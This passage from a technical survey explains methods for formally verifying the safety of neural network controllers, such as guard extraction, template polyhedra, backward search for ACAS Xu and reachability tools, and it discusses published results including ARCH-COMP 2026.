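From a gap of 45 m, the real car accelerates for four steps, reaches 8.4 m/s at a gap of 41.74 m and starts to brake. The model also allows it to keep accelerating. Four more steps bring it to 8.8 m/s at a gap of 38.32 m, where the stopping distance is 39.16 m, so it can no longer avoid a crash. If it accelerates whenever the ranges permit, its speed eventually alternates between 8.8 and 8.9 m/s, and it hits the car in front 5.2 seconds after the start. Only the first four steps of this run are possible in the real system.

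Overlap may also explain the time-outs. If both rules apply almost everywhere, a tool that follows each rule separately can have over a million sets of states after 20 steps, unless it merges the sets.

Bacci and colleagues call this baseline naive. Its failure is evidence against single-box guards, but a two-stage method can use better guards.

### Smaller cells or slanted edges

One remedy is to divide the region into cells and label each with every action that the network might choose there. If each cell in the cruise control example covers a single speed and one metre of gap, the 92 speeds give 4,140 cells. At each speed, the line d = 5v + 1 passes through at most one cell, and only that cell gets both labels. The model now allows acceleration only at gaps of at least 5v + 0.5 m. This reduces the margin h by at most half a metre, and the proof from the first section still works with small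 adjustments.

But that proof tracks the gap exactly. In most cell-based methods, the cells also serve as the sets of states in the second stage. After each step, the tool marks every cell that the new states touch, which adds a rounding error. At a closing speed of 1 m/s, the gap shrinks by 10 cm per step. A gap in the cell between 5 and 6 m can shrink to 4.9 m, so the tool marks the whole cell between 4 and 5 m. In the next step, the gap may seem to shrink by another metre.

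Braking from 8 m/s takes 80 steps, and the distance covered in each step can be rounded up to a whole number of cells. With one-metre cells, this increases the apparent stopping distance from 32.4 m to 80 m. With 20 cm cells it is 40 m, so a car that starts 40 m behind the other can still appear to hit it. With 10 cm cells it is 36 m, and the proof succeeds, but the grid needs 41,400 cells for a system with two variables, one of which has only 92 values.

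Each further variable multiplies the number of cells. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables need ten thousand cells, three need a million, and the six state variables in the cruise control of Bacci and colleagues would need a trillion. Julian and Kochenderfer warn of this growth and recommend using small cells only where they matter. For the mountain car, they kept splitting any cell in which the car might remain after one step, since such a cell could never drop out of the reach set.

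The other remedy is to keep the relation between gap and speed. The smallest value of d − 5v over the true guard of "accelerate" is 1. Adding the condition d − 5v ≥ 1 to the box recovers the exact guard, using one inequality instead of thousands of cells.

The inequality must have the right slope, though. If we track d − 4v instead, its smallest value over the guard is 0.8, and the model allows a car that starts at 40 m to accelerate five times in a row. The car is then moving at 8.5 m/s and needs 36.55 m to stop, but has only 35.90 m left. A plot of the guard would show the correct slope when there are two variables, but the possible slopes multiply as variables are added. A common choice is to bound each variable and the sum and difference of each pair, which gives 2n² directions for n variables, or 72 for six. None of these has a slope of 5. The boundary of a trained network also bends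 wherever a hidden unit switches, so a single guard may need many slanted pieces.

### Aircraft advisories, cell by cell

The two-stage method has had its clearest successes with aircraft. The ACAS X systems look up their advice to pilots in a large table that strains the memory of certified avionics, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space. These networks learn from the finished table rather than by trial and error, but they pose the same verification problem as reinforcement learning agents because the system issues whichever advisory scores highest. The bad states are near midair collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

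Some of the real systems were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two systems inspired by early versions of the real ones. VerticalCAS issues advisories to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS issues advisories to turn. Both choose a new advisory every second. Because the choice depends on the previous advisory, each system has a separate network for each previous advisory.

For every cell, network and advisory, ReluVal checks whether the network could issue that advisory anywhere in the cell. The second stage starts by marking all the cells in which an encounter can begin. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, it bounds the states one second later and marks every cell that they touch. For VerticalCAS, the bounds limit a combination of relative altitude and climb rate as well as each variable separately, which gives a narrower set than a box. If z is the relative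 altitude of the other aircraft and w is the pilot's climb rate, then 2z + w after the step equals 2z − w before it, whatever the pilot's acceleration.

Their early analysis of VerticalCAS covered only a 40-second countdown to the loss of horizontal separation, but two aircraft on the same course at the same speed could stay one above the other for much longer. The later analysis therefore continued past zero until a further step left the set of marked cells unchanged. Every subsequent set is then the same, so the proof covers all future time. VerticalCAS reached this fixed point 29 seconds after the countdown ended, and HorizontalCAS took 115 seconds. Such a computation is not guaranteed to reach a fixed point, but it did in all of their collision-avoidance experiments.

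The assumptions are fairly narrow. The VerticalCAS proof assumes that the other aircraft flies level and that the pilot responds at once, with an acceleration within 5 ft/s² of the expected value. The proof failed when this margin was raised to 6 ft/s², possibly only because of the overapproximation. It also failed when the pilot could respond three seconds late. The system may then reverse its advice while the pilot is still following the old advisory, and the cycle can repeat until the aircraft meet. Allowing only one reversal fixed this.

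The safety proof for HorizontalCAS was more fragile. It fixes the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s and assumes the other aircraft flies straight and the pilot turns at exactly the expected rate. The proof failed when the turn rate was allowed to vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks that alert more often, and these remained provably safe with turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second.

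They also modelled position errors of up to 5% by enlarging each cell before querying the network. ReluVal took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed because the guards overlapped. Many cells allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", so the model contained runs in which the advice keeps reversing until the aircraft collide.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the 45 networks that much of the verification literature uses as a benchmark. Each has six layers of 50 units, twice the width of the HorizontalCAS networks, and both aircraft may fly at a wide range of speeds. They changed the system to round the state to a grid before passing it to the network. All states in a grid cell then lead to the same advisory, so running the network once per cell gives the network's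 guards without a network verifier. This works for a network of any size or architecture.

They also searched backward from collisions to avoid covering the whole state space. They cut the set of collision states into small pieces. For each piece, they computed exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under a given advisory, and kept only the grid cells in which the network issues that advisory. They then repeated this step from the remaining cells. If no earlier states remain, no encounter of any length can end in that piece. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a collision.

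This argument has no step limit, so a completed search proves that encounters beginning outside the system's range stay safe for unbounded time. In principle, a search could continue forever along paths that never reach a valid start, but Bak and Tran did not observe this.

Over the full range of speeds, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Replaying these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, still produced collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already leaving the other's path when the system turned it back. Random simulation would have had trouble finding the more extreme cases. In encounters where the aircraft start at different altitudes, 150 million simulations found collisions only when the controlled aircraft flew at 343 ft/s or less, while the backward search found one at 964 ft/s.

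When they restricted that aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, the rounded system was safe. The table compares the computations.

| System | Method | Size | Horizon | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, early version | Forward over cells | 32.8 million queries | 40 s | Safe | 175 CPU-hours |
| VerticalCAS | Forward over cells | 52.5 million queries | Unbounded | Safe | 5.54 CPU-hours |
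| HorizontalCAS | Forward over cells | 14.8 billion queries | Unbounded | Safe | 227 CPU-hours |
| ACAS Xu, all speeds | Backward, rounded | 1.27 million pieces | Unbounded | Unsafe | Usually under 1 minute |
| ACAS Xu, 1,000–1,200 ft/s | Backward, rounded | 3.7 million cases | Unbounded | Safe if rounded | About 32 minutes |
| ACAS Xu, fixed speeds | Backward, rounded | 38,400 pieces | Unbounded | Safe if rounded | 60.6 seconds |

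The CPU-hours cover the queries to the networks. The CPU-hours for VerticalCAS fell mainly because ReluVal replaced Reluplex and completed about 50 times as many queries per hour.

The last row uses the same fixed speeds as HorizontalCAS, and Bak and Tran compare its 60.6 seconds with the 227 CPU-hours. Their machine had 128 virtual processors, so 60.6 seconds could represent up to about two hours of processor time, which is still roughly a hundred times less. Splitting the speeds in HorizontalCAS into the 132 combinations that Bak and Tran used for their first search would increase the forward method's computation to about 30,000 CPU-hours at the same rate.

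The two kinds of proof also differ in what they guarantee. Julian and Kochenderfer overapproximate the guards of the network itself, so their proofs apply to the network as trained. Rounding is not an overapproximation, because in some states the original network may choose an action that the rounded one never chooses there. A proof that the rounded system is safe therefore does not imply that the original is safe, as Bak and Tran state, and an aircraft would have to use the rounding step too for the proof to apply. Bak and Tran suggest that this could be attractive for certification, since the controller would then behave like a large lookup table, usually with a small loss in performance.

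Bak and Tran's proof also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 ft/s each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks. The collision zone is 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran say that standard methods for continuous time could close this gap by enlarging the sets.

### Reducing the part that needs checking

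Other closed-loop studies of these systems have covered smaller problems. *Evaluation of neural network verification methods for air to air* proposes ten closed-loop properties as a benchmark and checks them with two reachability tools, but only for aircraft at the same altitude, which involves five of the 45 networks. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the cell-based approach to ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, again with smaller networks.

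Much of the state space may not need detailed analysis. Julian and Kochenderfer found that HorizontalCAS could ignore an approaching aircraft until it was fairly close and still provably avoid it, so coarse cells would be enough for the more distant states. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* similarly focuses on critical states, where the choice of action determines whether the system stays safe. It finds these states with reachability analysis, then checks the network exhaustively on them alone. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) goes further by obtaining the safe actions from a theorem proved in advance. Checking a vertical collision-avoidance network then took between 47 and 300 seconds.

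The burden of modelling the environment still limits proofs over many steps, according to the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues. Its overview table lists only three multi-step methods, and none extracts guards in this way.

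## Encoding the network and the dynamics in one optimisation problem

Bacci and colleagues build up the reach set one step at a time and include the network in the optimisation problems for each step, instead of describing each guard in advance. The solver only has to work out how the network behaves on the current set of states, which is usually a small part of the state space.

### Polyhedra with fixed directions

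The method stores sets of states as template polyhedra. A template is a finite list of directions in the state space, which the user picks before the proof starts. For a set X and a direction δ, the support function gives the largest value that the weighted sum ⟨δ, x⟩ takes on X:

    ρ_X(δ) = sup { ⟨δ, x⟩ : x in X }

The template polyhedron of X is the set of all states x with ⟨δ, x⟩ ≤ ρ_X(δ) for every δ in the template. It is the smallest polyhedron with faces in these directions that contains X.

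In the simplified cruise control, the four directions d, −d, v and −v produce rectangles. For the initial states, the support values of d and −d are 45 and −40, which means 40 ≤ d ≤ 45. Adding the directions d + v, d − v and their negatives produces octagons. A template may also leave out some directions so that the polyhedron can extend to infinity, which is essential for the full cruise control.

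Polyhedra with the same template are easy to compare. One lies inside another exactly when none of its support values is larger.

### One step as a batch of optimisation problems

The post operator takes a set of states and returns an overapproximation of the states reachable in one step. The set X_t is a union of polyhedra, and the operator treats each of them separately, once for every action a and every case of the dynamics (a bouncing ball has two cases, flight and impact). For each direction δ in the template, it solves this problem:

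    maximise    ⟨δ, x′⟩
    subject to  x lies in the current polyhedron
                y = g(x) + e
                the network chooses a when it observes y
                x′ = f(x, a) + c
                c and e lie in their permitted sets

The condition on the network becomes the big-M inequalities described earlier, so with linear dynamics the whole problem is a MILP. The solver maximises over the state x, the disturbance c and the sensor error e, so each maximum covers their worst combination and gives one support value. Together, these values define a polyhedron that contains every state reachable through this action and this case. If the constraints cannot be satisfied, the network never takes action a there, and the operator moves on. The next set, X_{t+1}, is the union of all the polyhedra found.

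The polyhedra can contain states that the system never reaches. Suppose an agent accelerates at gaps from 40 to 41 m and from 44 to 45 m but brakes at the gaps in between. The solver computes only extreme values, so the polyhedron for "accelerate" also covers the states that the car would reach by accelerating from those middle gaps. The error stays small as long as the polyhedra are small.

With two actions, one case and eight directions, each polyhedron requires at most 16 MILPs.

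### Two steps of the simplified cruise control

The initial set X₀ has a closing speed of 8 m/s and gaps from 40 to 45 m. For the action "accelerate" and the direction d, the solver maximises the new gap d − 0.8 over the states where the network accelerates. The best choice is d = 45, which gives 44.2 m. For the direction −d, it needs the smallest gap at which the network accelerates. That is 41 m, since 5v + 1 = 41, and the new gap is 40.2 m. The directions v and −v both return a speed of 8.1 m/s. The same four questions for "brake" complete the step:

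    accelerate:  d in [41, 45]  →  d′ in [40.2, 44.2],  v′ = 8.1
    brake:       d in [40, 41]  →  d′ in [39.2, 40.2],  v′ = 7.9

X₁ is the union of these two sets. Merging them into one rectangle would add states such as 8.1 m/s at 39.2 m, which the car cannot reach in one step.

In the second step, the network switches at 41.5 m for a closing speed of 8.1 m/s, so the first set splits again. Accelerating leads to gaps from 40.69 to 43.39 m at 8.2 m/s, and braking leads to gaps from 39.39 to 40.69 m at 8.0 m/s. For the second set, at 7.9 m/s, the network switches at 40.5 m, which is beyond the largest gap in the set. The problem for "accelerate" therefore has no solution, and braking leads to gaps from 38.41 to 39.41 m at 7.8 m/s. X₂ consists of these three sets.

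Rectangles are exact in this example because every set has a single speed, and at a single speed each guard is a range of gaps. The boxes that failed in the previous section had to represent each guard over all speeds at once, whereas here the solver applies the exact guard to a small set before computing the rectangle.

### Tables for dynamics that are not linear

A MILP cannot contain a sine or a product of two variables. The cart-pole's equations of motion contain both, because the accelerations of the pole and cart depend on the pole's angle and angular velocity through trigonometric formulas. Bacci and colleagues replace such formulas with a lookup table and keep the linear equations exact.

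To build the table, they first enclose the relevant variables in a box and cut it into cells. Bacci does this by repeated halving, until no cell is wider than a limit that the user sets. For each cell, interval arithmetic gives a range guaranteed to contain the formula's value. Suppose the formula is sin θ and one cell covers θ from 0.1 to 0.2. The output range for that cell is about 0.0998 to 0.1987, and the solver may combine any θ in the cell with any output in that range.

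The MILP receives one variable z_i per cell, which must be 0 or 1. If cell i runs from l_i to u_i and its outputs from p_i to q_i, the constraints (in a slightly simpler but equivalent form to the published one) are

    z₁ + z₂ + … + z_κ = 1
    Σ l_i z_i  ≤  θ  ≤  Σ u_i z_i
    Σ p_i z_i  ≤  output  ≤  Σ q_i z_i

Exactly one z_i equals 1, so each sum reduces to the bound for that cell. Smaller cells make the table more accurate but add whole-number variables for the solver to search over. The table also requires a bounded box, so the template must bound every variable that appears in a nonlinear formula.

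### Why the computation may stop

The procedure computes X₁, X₂ and so on, and after each step it makes two checks. If the new set contains a bad state, it stops without a verdict, since the violation may be spurious. It returns "safe" at the first step k for which

    X_k ⊆ X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ X_{k−1}

provided that none of these sets contains a bad state.

To see that this suffices, let U be the union on the right. It contains every initial state, because X₀ does. Any state s in U belongs to some X_i with i at most k − 1, and since the post operator overapproximates, every successor of s belongs to X_{i+1}. If i + 1 is less than k, then X_{i+1} is one of the sets that make up U. If i + 1 equals k, then X_{i+1} lies inside U by the test. No step leaves U, so U is an inductive invariant. Since U also contains no bad states, the system is safe for unbounded time.

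The test needs the union of all earlier sets because the system can cycle through several states without settling on one. In the simplified cruise control, a car that reaches a gap of 0.995 m with zero closing speed will brake, drift back to 1.005 m, accelerate, brake again and return to 0.995 m after four steps. Its state always differs from the one just before, so a test against only the previous set would fail forever. A test against the union succeeds once a full cycle has passed. All cars in the example settle into such cycles after roughly 300 steps (30 seconds), and then no new states appear.

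Checking whether a polyhedron lies inside a union of polyhedra can be harder than comparing it with a single polyhedron. For example, gaps from 40.2 to 44.2 m lie inside the union of [40, 42] and [42, 45], but inside neither range alone. A program that compares polyhedra only in pairs is still sound, but may need more steps to detect that it has finished.

### Rectangles, octagons and a template made by hand

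Bacci and colleagues analysed one cruise-control network with three templates, and the choice of template determined whether they could prove it safe. They had rewarded the agent for keeping a distance of 10 m, and the cars started 20 to 40 m apart. With rectangles, the computed set included a distance of zero, so the proof failed. With octagons, the set excluded zero, but the computation kept producing new polyhedra and never finished. A template designed for this system led to a proof.

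The cause is that the model stores the absolute positions of both cars, while safety depends on the difference between them. A rectangle records a range for each position but not which positions occur together. Suppose the lead car is between 40 and 50 m along the road and the ego car between 0 and 10 m, at a closing speed of 8 m/s, and the agent accelerates only at gaps of at least 41 m. The accelerating states have lead positions from 41 to 50 m and ego positions from 0 to 9 m. The rectangle with these ranges includes gaps down to 41 − 9 = 32 m, so it readmits most of the gaps that the guard ruled out. The smallest rectangle containing the braking states is the whole square, with gaps from 30 to 50 m.

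The position ranges therefore hardly shrink, and the gap stays uncertain by up to 20 m. Once the real car approaches its target gap of 10 m, a set that wide will include a crash.

Octagons solve this problem because one of their directions is the difference between the two positions. But they also bound each position separately, which is unnecessary because safety doesn't depend on the individual positions. The lead car moves 2.8 m per step, so after four steps its range has moved from 40–50 m to 51.2–61.2 m and no longer overlaps the initial one. Every new polyhedron lies further down the road than the earlier ones, so the test can never succeed, even if the gap and the speeds repeat exactly.

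The custom template has eight directions, which bound four quantities from above and below:

- the ego car's acceleration
- the lead car's speed
- the difference between the two speeds
- the difference between the two positions

It leaves absolute position unconstrained, so each polyhedron extends along the whole road. A pair of cars at kilometre 5 therefore fits inside a polyhedron computed for the same gap and speeds at kilometre 0. This discards no relevant information, because neither the agent's observations nor the equations for the gap depend on where the cars are on the road.

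The template is effectively a rectangle in better coordinates. It has no slanted direction relating the gap to the speed, although the earlier analysis of guards showed how useful such a direction can be. The method does not need one here because all cars start at the same speed and every action sets the acceleration to a fixed value. Each polyhedron is therefore little more than a range of gaps at one speed, as in the simplified example. If the cars started at a range of speeds, the template would probably need more directions.

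### Experiments on three control problems

Bacci and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All networks had two hidden layers of ReLU units, with 32 units per layer for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other two tasks. Verification ran on a four-core desktop processor with a limit of 300 seconds per agent.

In the bouncing-ball task, the agent can do nothing or hit the ball downwards, which adds 4 m/s to its downward speed. The ball starts from a height of 7 to 10 m and keeps 90% of its speed at each bounce, so without hits it would come to rest, which counts as the bad state. The reward favours a moving ball and penalises each hit. Training used episodes of at most 1,000 steps and produced 11 agents, each from a different random seed.

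The cruise control experiments used 22 agents and two reward functions. The first gave one point per step without a crash, and the second also penalised deviations from a target distance. Agents trained on the first had to achieve an average score of 1,000, the maximum, before verification began. Verification was run with exact sensors and again with errors of up to 0.05 in both the gap and the speed.

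In the cart-pole task, the pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright. The six agents came from three reward functions and two step lengths, 0.02 and 0.001 seconds, with episodes of up to 8,000 steps. The template was an octagon over only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Standard rectangles and octagons over all four variables failed on every agent.

| Task | Template | Proved safe | Steps k | Polyhedra | Time |
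|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor errors | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

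The last three columns are averages over the successful proofs, and the number of polyhedra excludes redundant ones. For cruise control with exact sensors, the computation closed after an average of 467 steps, less than half the length of a training episode. For the cart-pole with short steps, 27 steps correspond to 27 milliseconds of motion, but the result holds for all time.

The counts also suggest that the sets rarely split. With two actions, the number of polyhedra could double at every step, but the cruise-control proofs ended with about 1.3 polyhedra per step. Most polyhedra probably lay entirely on one side of the network's decision boundary, or split into pieces that earlier polyhedra already covered.

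Sensor errors reduced the number of proofs from 20 to 5. In the simplified cruise control, an error of 0.05 in both readings could shift the switching point by 0.3 m either way. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the network might then accelerate at any gap above 40.7 m and brake at any gap below 41.3 m. After the first step, the gap is 39.9 to 44.2 m if it accelerates and 39.2 to 40.5 m if it brakes. Both ranges are larger than before, and the overlap recurs at every later switch.

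With these errors, the method proved only five agents safe within 300 seconds. The other 17 may include safe agents whose proofs take longer or need a different template, so the experiment doesn't establish Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that only a small fraction of the agents remain safe. The five successful proofs took fewer steps and less time on average than the proofs without errors, presumably because only the easier cases finished.

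They found no strong link between the reward function and whether an agent could be proved safe. Shorter time steps did help on the cart-pole. One likely reason is that the lookup table gives ranges for accelerations, and the resulting velocity error is proportional to the step length.

### A starting region that no car survives

If the proofs are correct, the cruise control results must come from a different starting region than the published one. In the published region, the lead car starts between 40 and 50 m and the ego car between 0 and 10 m, with the ego car moving at 36 m/s. With the lead car at 28 m/s, the gap can be as small as 30 m at a closing speed of 8 m/s.

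In the simplified example, where the brakes are equally strong, stopping from this speed takes 32.4 m. In the model of Bacci and colleagues, the distance is at least as long, because an action changes the acceleration first and the speed only one step later. A car that starts 30 m behind the other will therefore crash whatever the network does, so no sound method can prove any agent safe from this region, let alone 20 of 22.

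Bacci gives the same positions, speed and results in his thesis and does not comment on the conflict. The example with three templates starts the cars 20 to 40 m apart but gives no starting speed. From 20 m, a car can avoid a crash only if the closing speed is at most about 6 m/s.

The training procedure suggests a misprint rather than false proofs. Agents train from starting states in the same region that the proof covers. If the positions were spread evenly over the published region, about 3% of episodes would begin with a gap under 32.4 m and end in an unavoidable crash. An agent could then reach the required average of 1,000 points only through a lucky sample of starts. A slightly larger minimum gap or a lower speed would remove the problem. But an error in the verification program could also explain the conflict. Checking the starting region in Bacci and colleagues' published source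 code would help settle the question.

The printed equations for the bouncing ball apply the bounce whenever the previous height is zero or less, and they set the new height to zero. Taken literally, these equations would make the ball bounce again at the next step and never leave the ground, so the program presumably also checks the direction of motion.

None of this affects the argument for the fixed-point test, but it means the 20 out of 22 figure is evidence that the method can find invariants for networks of this size, not that these agents are safe from the starting region in the paper.

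### Where the method gives no answer

The procedure may never terminate, even when a simple invariant exists. Suppose a car closes 1% of the remaining gap at every step, starting from 10 to 20 m, and only negative gaps count as bad. The range from 0 to 20 m is an invariant. But each computed set includes gaps closer to zero than any before, so the test never succeeds. Program analysers often deal with this by widening, which means enlarging a set after a few steps in the hope that the larger set is an invariant. Bacci and colleagues describe no widening step and rely on the template to make the sets coarse enough.

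The procedure also stops without a proof when a computed set touches a bad state. It neither searches for a real crash nor adjusts the template. Bacci and colleagues list automatic refinement as future work.

They chose their templates by hand, using their knowledge of each system. This work has to be done for each environment rather than each agent, and one template was enough for 20 differently trained cruise-control networks. It was easy to see that absolute position doesn't matter for two cars on a straight road, but finding a similar simplification may be much harder for a system with dozens of variables.

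A template that leaves variables free also demands more of the network. The cruise-control agent observes only the gap and its own speed, and the template bounds both. The cart-pole agent's observations include the position and speed of the cart, which its template ignores. After the first step, the solver can combine a given pole angle with any cart position and speed that the constraints allow. The agent has to keep the pole upright in all of these combinations, including many that never occur. This may explain some of the failures.

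The free variables also create a possible soundness problem. The big-M encoding needs a large enough constant M, which Bacci suggests deriving from the reachable range or finding by experiment. But if the cart's position is unbounded, no finite M is large enough for a network that gives any weight to the position. The published encoding then leaves out states in which the cart is very far away or very fast, so the proof strictly covers the pole only as long as the cart never reaches them. A separate bound on the cart's movement would fix this, but Bacci and colleagues removed the usual limit on its position and let it move freely.

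### Automatic templates and continuous actions

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Bacci and Parker, partly automates the choice of template and reuses the post operator for agents that choose their actions at random. It samples the policy to find the boundary where the preferred action changes, and derives the template's slopes from that boundary. It also splits polyhedra automatically when the policy behaves too differently across the states they cover. A slope that matches the boundary should reduce the number of splits, for the same reason that the condition d − 5v ≥ 1 described the guard of the simplified cruise control exactly. But the chosen templates had no clear advantage in the cruise-control experiments. The guarantees also cover only a finite number of steps.

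*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) returns to unbounded time and removes the template. Its method divides the state space with linear constraints of any slope. It starts with only the condition that defines the bad states and adds constraints whenever it finds a spurious counterexample, a kind of refinement that the 2021 method lacked. However, every state variable must be a whole number within fixed limits, so a model of two cars would need to discretise the gap and the speeds.

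Another option is to train the controller with verification in mind. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) gradually lengthens the horizon over which a controller is provably safe, and reuses information from earlier verification runs. On five control problems, it achieved horizons up to ten times as long as those of the best previous methods, but these horizons are still finite.

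All the proofs in the table concern agents with two actions, whereas many controllers output a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle. The encoding could handle continuous actions if the dynamics are linear in the output. An equation setting the control signal equal to the output would replace the inequalities that select the highest score. But there would no longer be a split by action, which kept each polyhedron in the cruise-control proofs at a single acceleration and therefore a single speed. With continuous actions, one polyhedron would contain a range of accelerations and soon a range of speeds, and a rectangular template could not represent which speed belongs to which gap. Bacci and colleagues mention continuous actions as a possible extension but do not test them.

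Wang and Althoff instead obtain an infinite-horizon guarantee for continuous actions by checking safety while the vehicle drives. Their motion planner runs reachability analysis using predictions of the space that other vehicles could occupy, and keeps a fail-safe trajectory available alongside the intended one. The guarantee therefore does not require a proof that the network would be safe without these checks.

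## Bounded-horizon verification and reachability tools

Many verification tools handle continuous actions and continuous time, but they prove safety only up to a fixed horizon. Bounded model checking encodes every step up to the horizon as one large problem and uses a solver to search for a trajectory that reaches a bad state. Reachability analysis computes an overapproximation of the reachable states one step at a time and stops at the horizon.

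### Unrolling the loop into one problem

Bounded model checking copies the network's constraints and the environment's equations k times, with separate variables for each step. Each copy's output state is the next copy's input state. A final constraint requires at least one of the k states to be bad. Any solution contains a starting state and all the actions and states that follow, so it is a complete counterexample. If there is no solution, no trajectory reaches a bad state within k steps.

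Suppose the simplified cruise control brakes too late because it switches at d = 3v + 1 instead of d = 5v + 1. With k = 50, the constraints have no solution and the verdict is "safe", but with k = 51 the solver finds a crash. A car that starts 40.1 m behind the other accelerates for 14 steps, reaches 9.4 m/s, brakes for 37 steps and hits the car in front while closing at 5.7 m/s.

This counterexample is real because the equations link every state to the one before it without rounding or enlarging anything. The same holds for any ReLU network with linear dynamics, apart from the solver's numerical tolerances. If a lookup table replaces a nonlinear formula, spurious counterexamples can reappear.

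The drawback is that the problem grows with every step. For the cruise-control agents of Bacci and colleagues, each step adds a copy of the network with 128 variables that must be 0 or 1, so ten steps need 1,280 variables and a thousand steps need 128,000. In the worst case, each step multiplies the number of activation patterns by 2^128. The post operator of Bacci and colleagues avoids this growth by keeping only the current set of states and discarding the path that led there. Each of its problems contains a single copy of the network, however long the proof becomes.

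Marzari and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for single decisions. Satisfiability methods are especially useful for debugging because they return an input that violates the property. Reachability methods bound the outputs for a whole region of inputs at once, but the bounds are sometimes too loose to show whether the property holds.

### Pushing a set through the loop

A reachability tool has to represent its sets with some shape, and plain boxes work badly with feedback. For example, if x starts between −1 and 1 and a controller subtracts half of x at every step, the true range halves each time. But a tool that stores only ranges adds the correction's range, [−0.5, 0.5], to x's range, [−1, 1], and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58, while the true one is about ±0.001.

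Zonotopes preserve the dependence between the state and the correction by expressing every quantity as a linear formula in shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. With x = ε, the correction is −0.5ε and the new state is exactly 0.5ε. Linear layers and linear dynamics add no error, but a ReLU does if its input could be either negative or positive. If the input s lies between −11 and 19, for example, the output lies between the parallel lines 19s/30 and 19(s + 11)/30, and the tool adds a new unknown for the position between them.

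Star sets, used by the tool NNV, also allow linear constraints among the unknowns. NNV can therefore use the tighter triangle around a ReLU, or split the set where s is zero, which is exact but produces two sets. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the remaining error. It suits differential equations because it can enclose the state at every instant between two controller decisions.

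*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes current tools that combine these techniques. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets because they allow products of the unknowns. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the physics and zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach also uses Taylor models for the physics, and combines them with linear bounds on the network's outputs, computed with a linear relaxation method called CROWN.

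### How the error builds up

All of these shapes still leave some error at each step, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. A toy rule illustrates what can happen. Let r be half the width of the set, and suppose that one step changes it to

    0.9r + 0.2r²

The first term is the true behaviour, in which the controller shrinks the set by 10% per step. The second is the approximation error, which grows with the square of the width, as it does when a straight line replaces a smooth curve.

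The computed half-width r grows if it starts above 0.5 and shrinks if it starts below, because at 0.5 the error exactly cancels the controller's effect. Starting from 0.6, r reaches 6.5 after 20 steps and over 600 after 23, although the true half-width has shrunk to 0.07 by step 20. If the tool cuts the starting set in half and treats each part separately, r starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.08 after 20 steps.

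Splitting is therefore the standard remedy, but the number of pieces multiplies with each variable the tool has to split. Marzari and colleagues note that the overapproximation of an early method for neural feedback loops also became coarser as the horizon grew, and that the method needed splitting to stay precise.

### Results from the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, and one of its categories covers neural network controllers. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks in this category. *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) judged all four tools repeatable. NNV did not take part, but Manzanas Lopez (2025) gives its results from the year before on the same benchmarks and hardware.

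The table shows how long successful proofs took. A dash means the tool reached no verdict or the report lists no result for it.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50 decisions) | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 27 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50 decisions) | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s (30 decisions) | 412 s | 135 s | – | – |
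| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s (30 decisions) | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 405 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40 decisions) | – | – | – | – |

The quadrotor has to climb to a set altitude and hold it. CROWN-Reach proved this by dividing the starting region into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting region a hundred times narrower in each of six variables, and covering the full region would take 10^12 pieces of that size.

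In the navigation task, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Its two controllers have the same architecture and were both trained with reinforcement learning, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. This made CORA's proof about 180 times faster, so the difficulty of a proof depends on how a network behaves as well as its size.

The docking controller, also trained by reinforcement learning, must keep its speed below a limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulations look stable, but the reachable set that CORA computes explodes. The nonlinear speed limit, which Sasaki and colleagues blame, cannot be the whole explanation, because JuliaReach proves the same property when the starting velocities are half as large. The published starting region leaves very little room for error. In its worst corner, the spacecraft moves at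 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so overestimating the speed by 2% would produce a spurious violation. Halving the velocities lowers the speed in that corner to 0.198 m/s.

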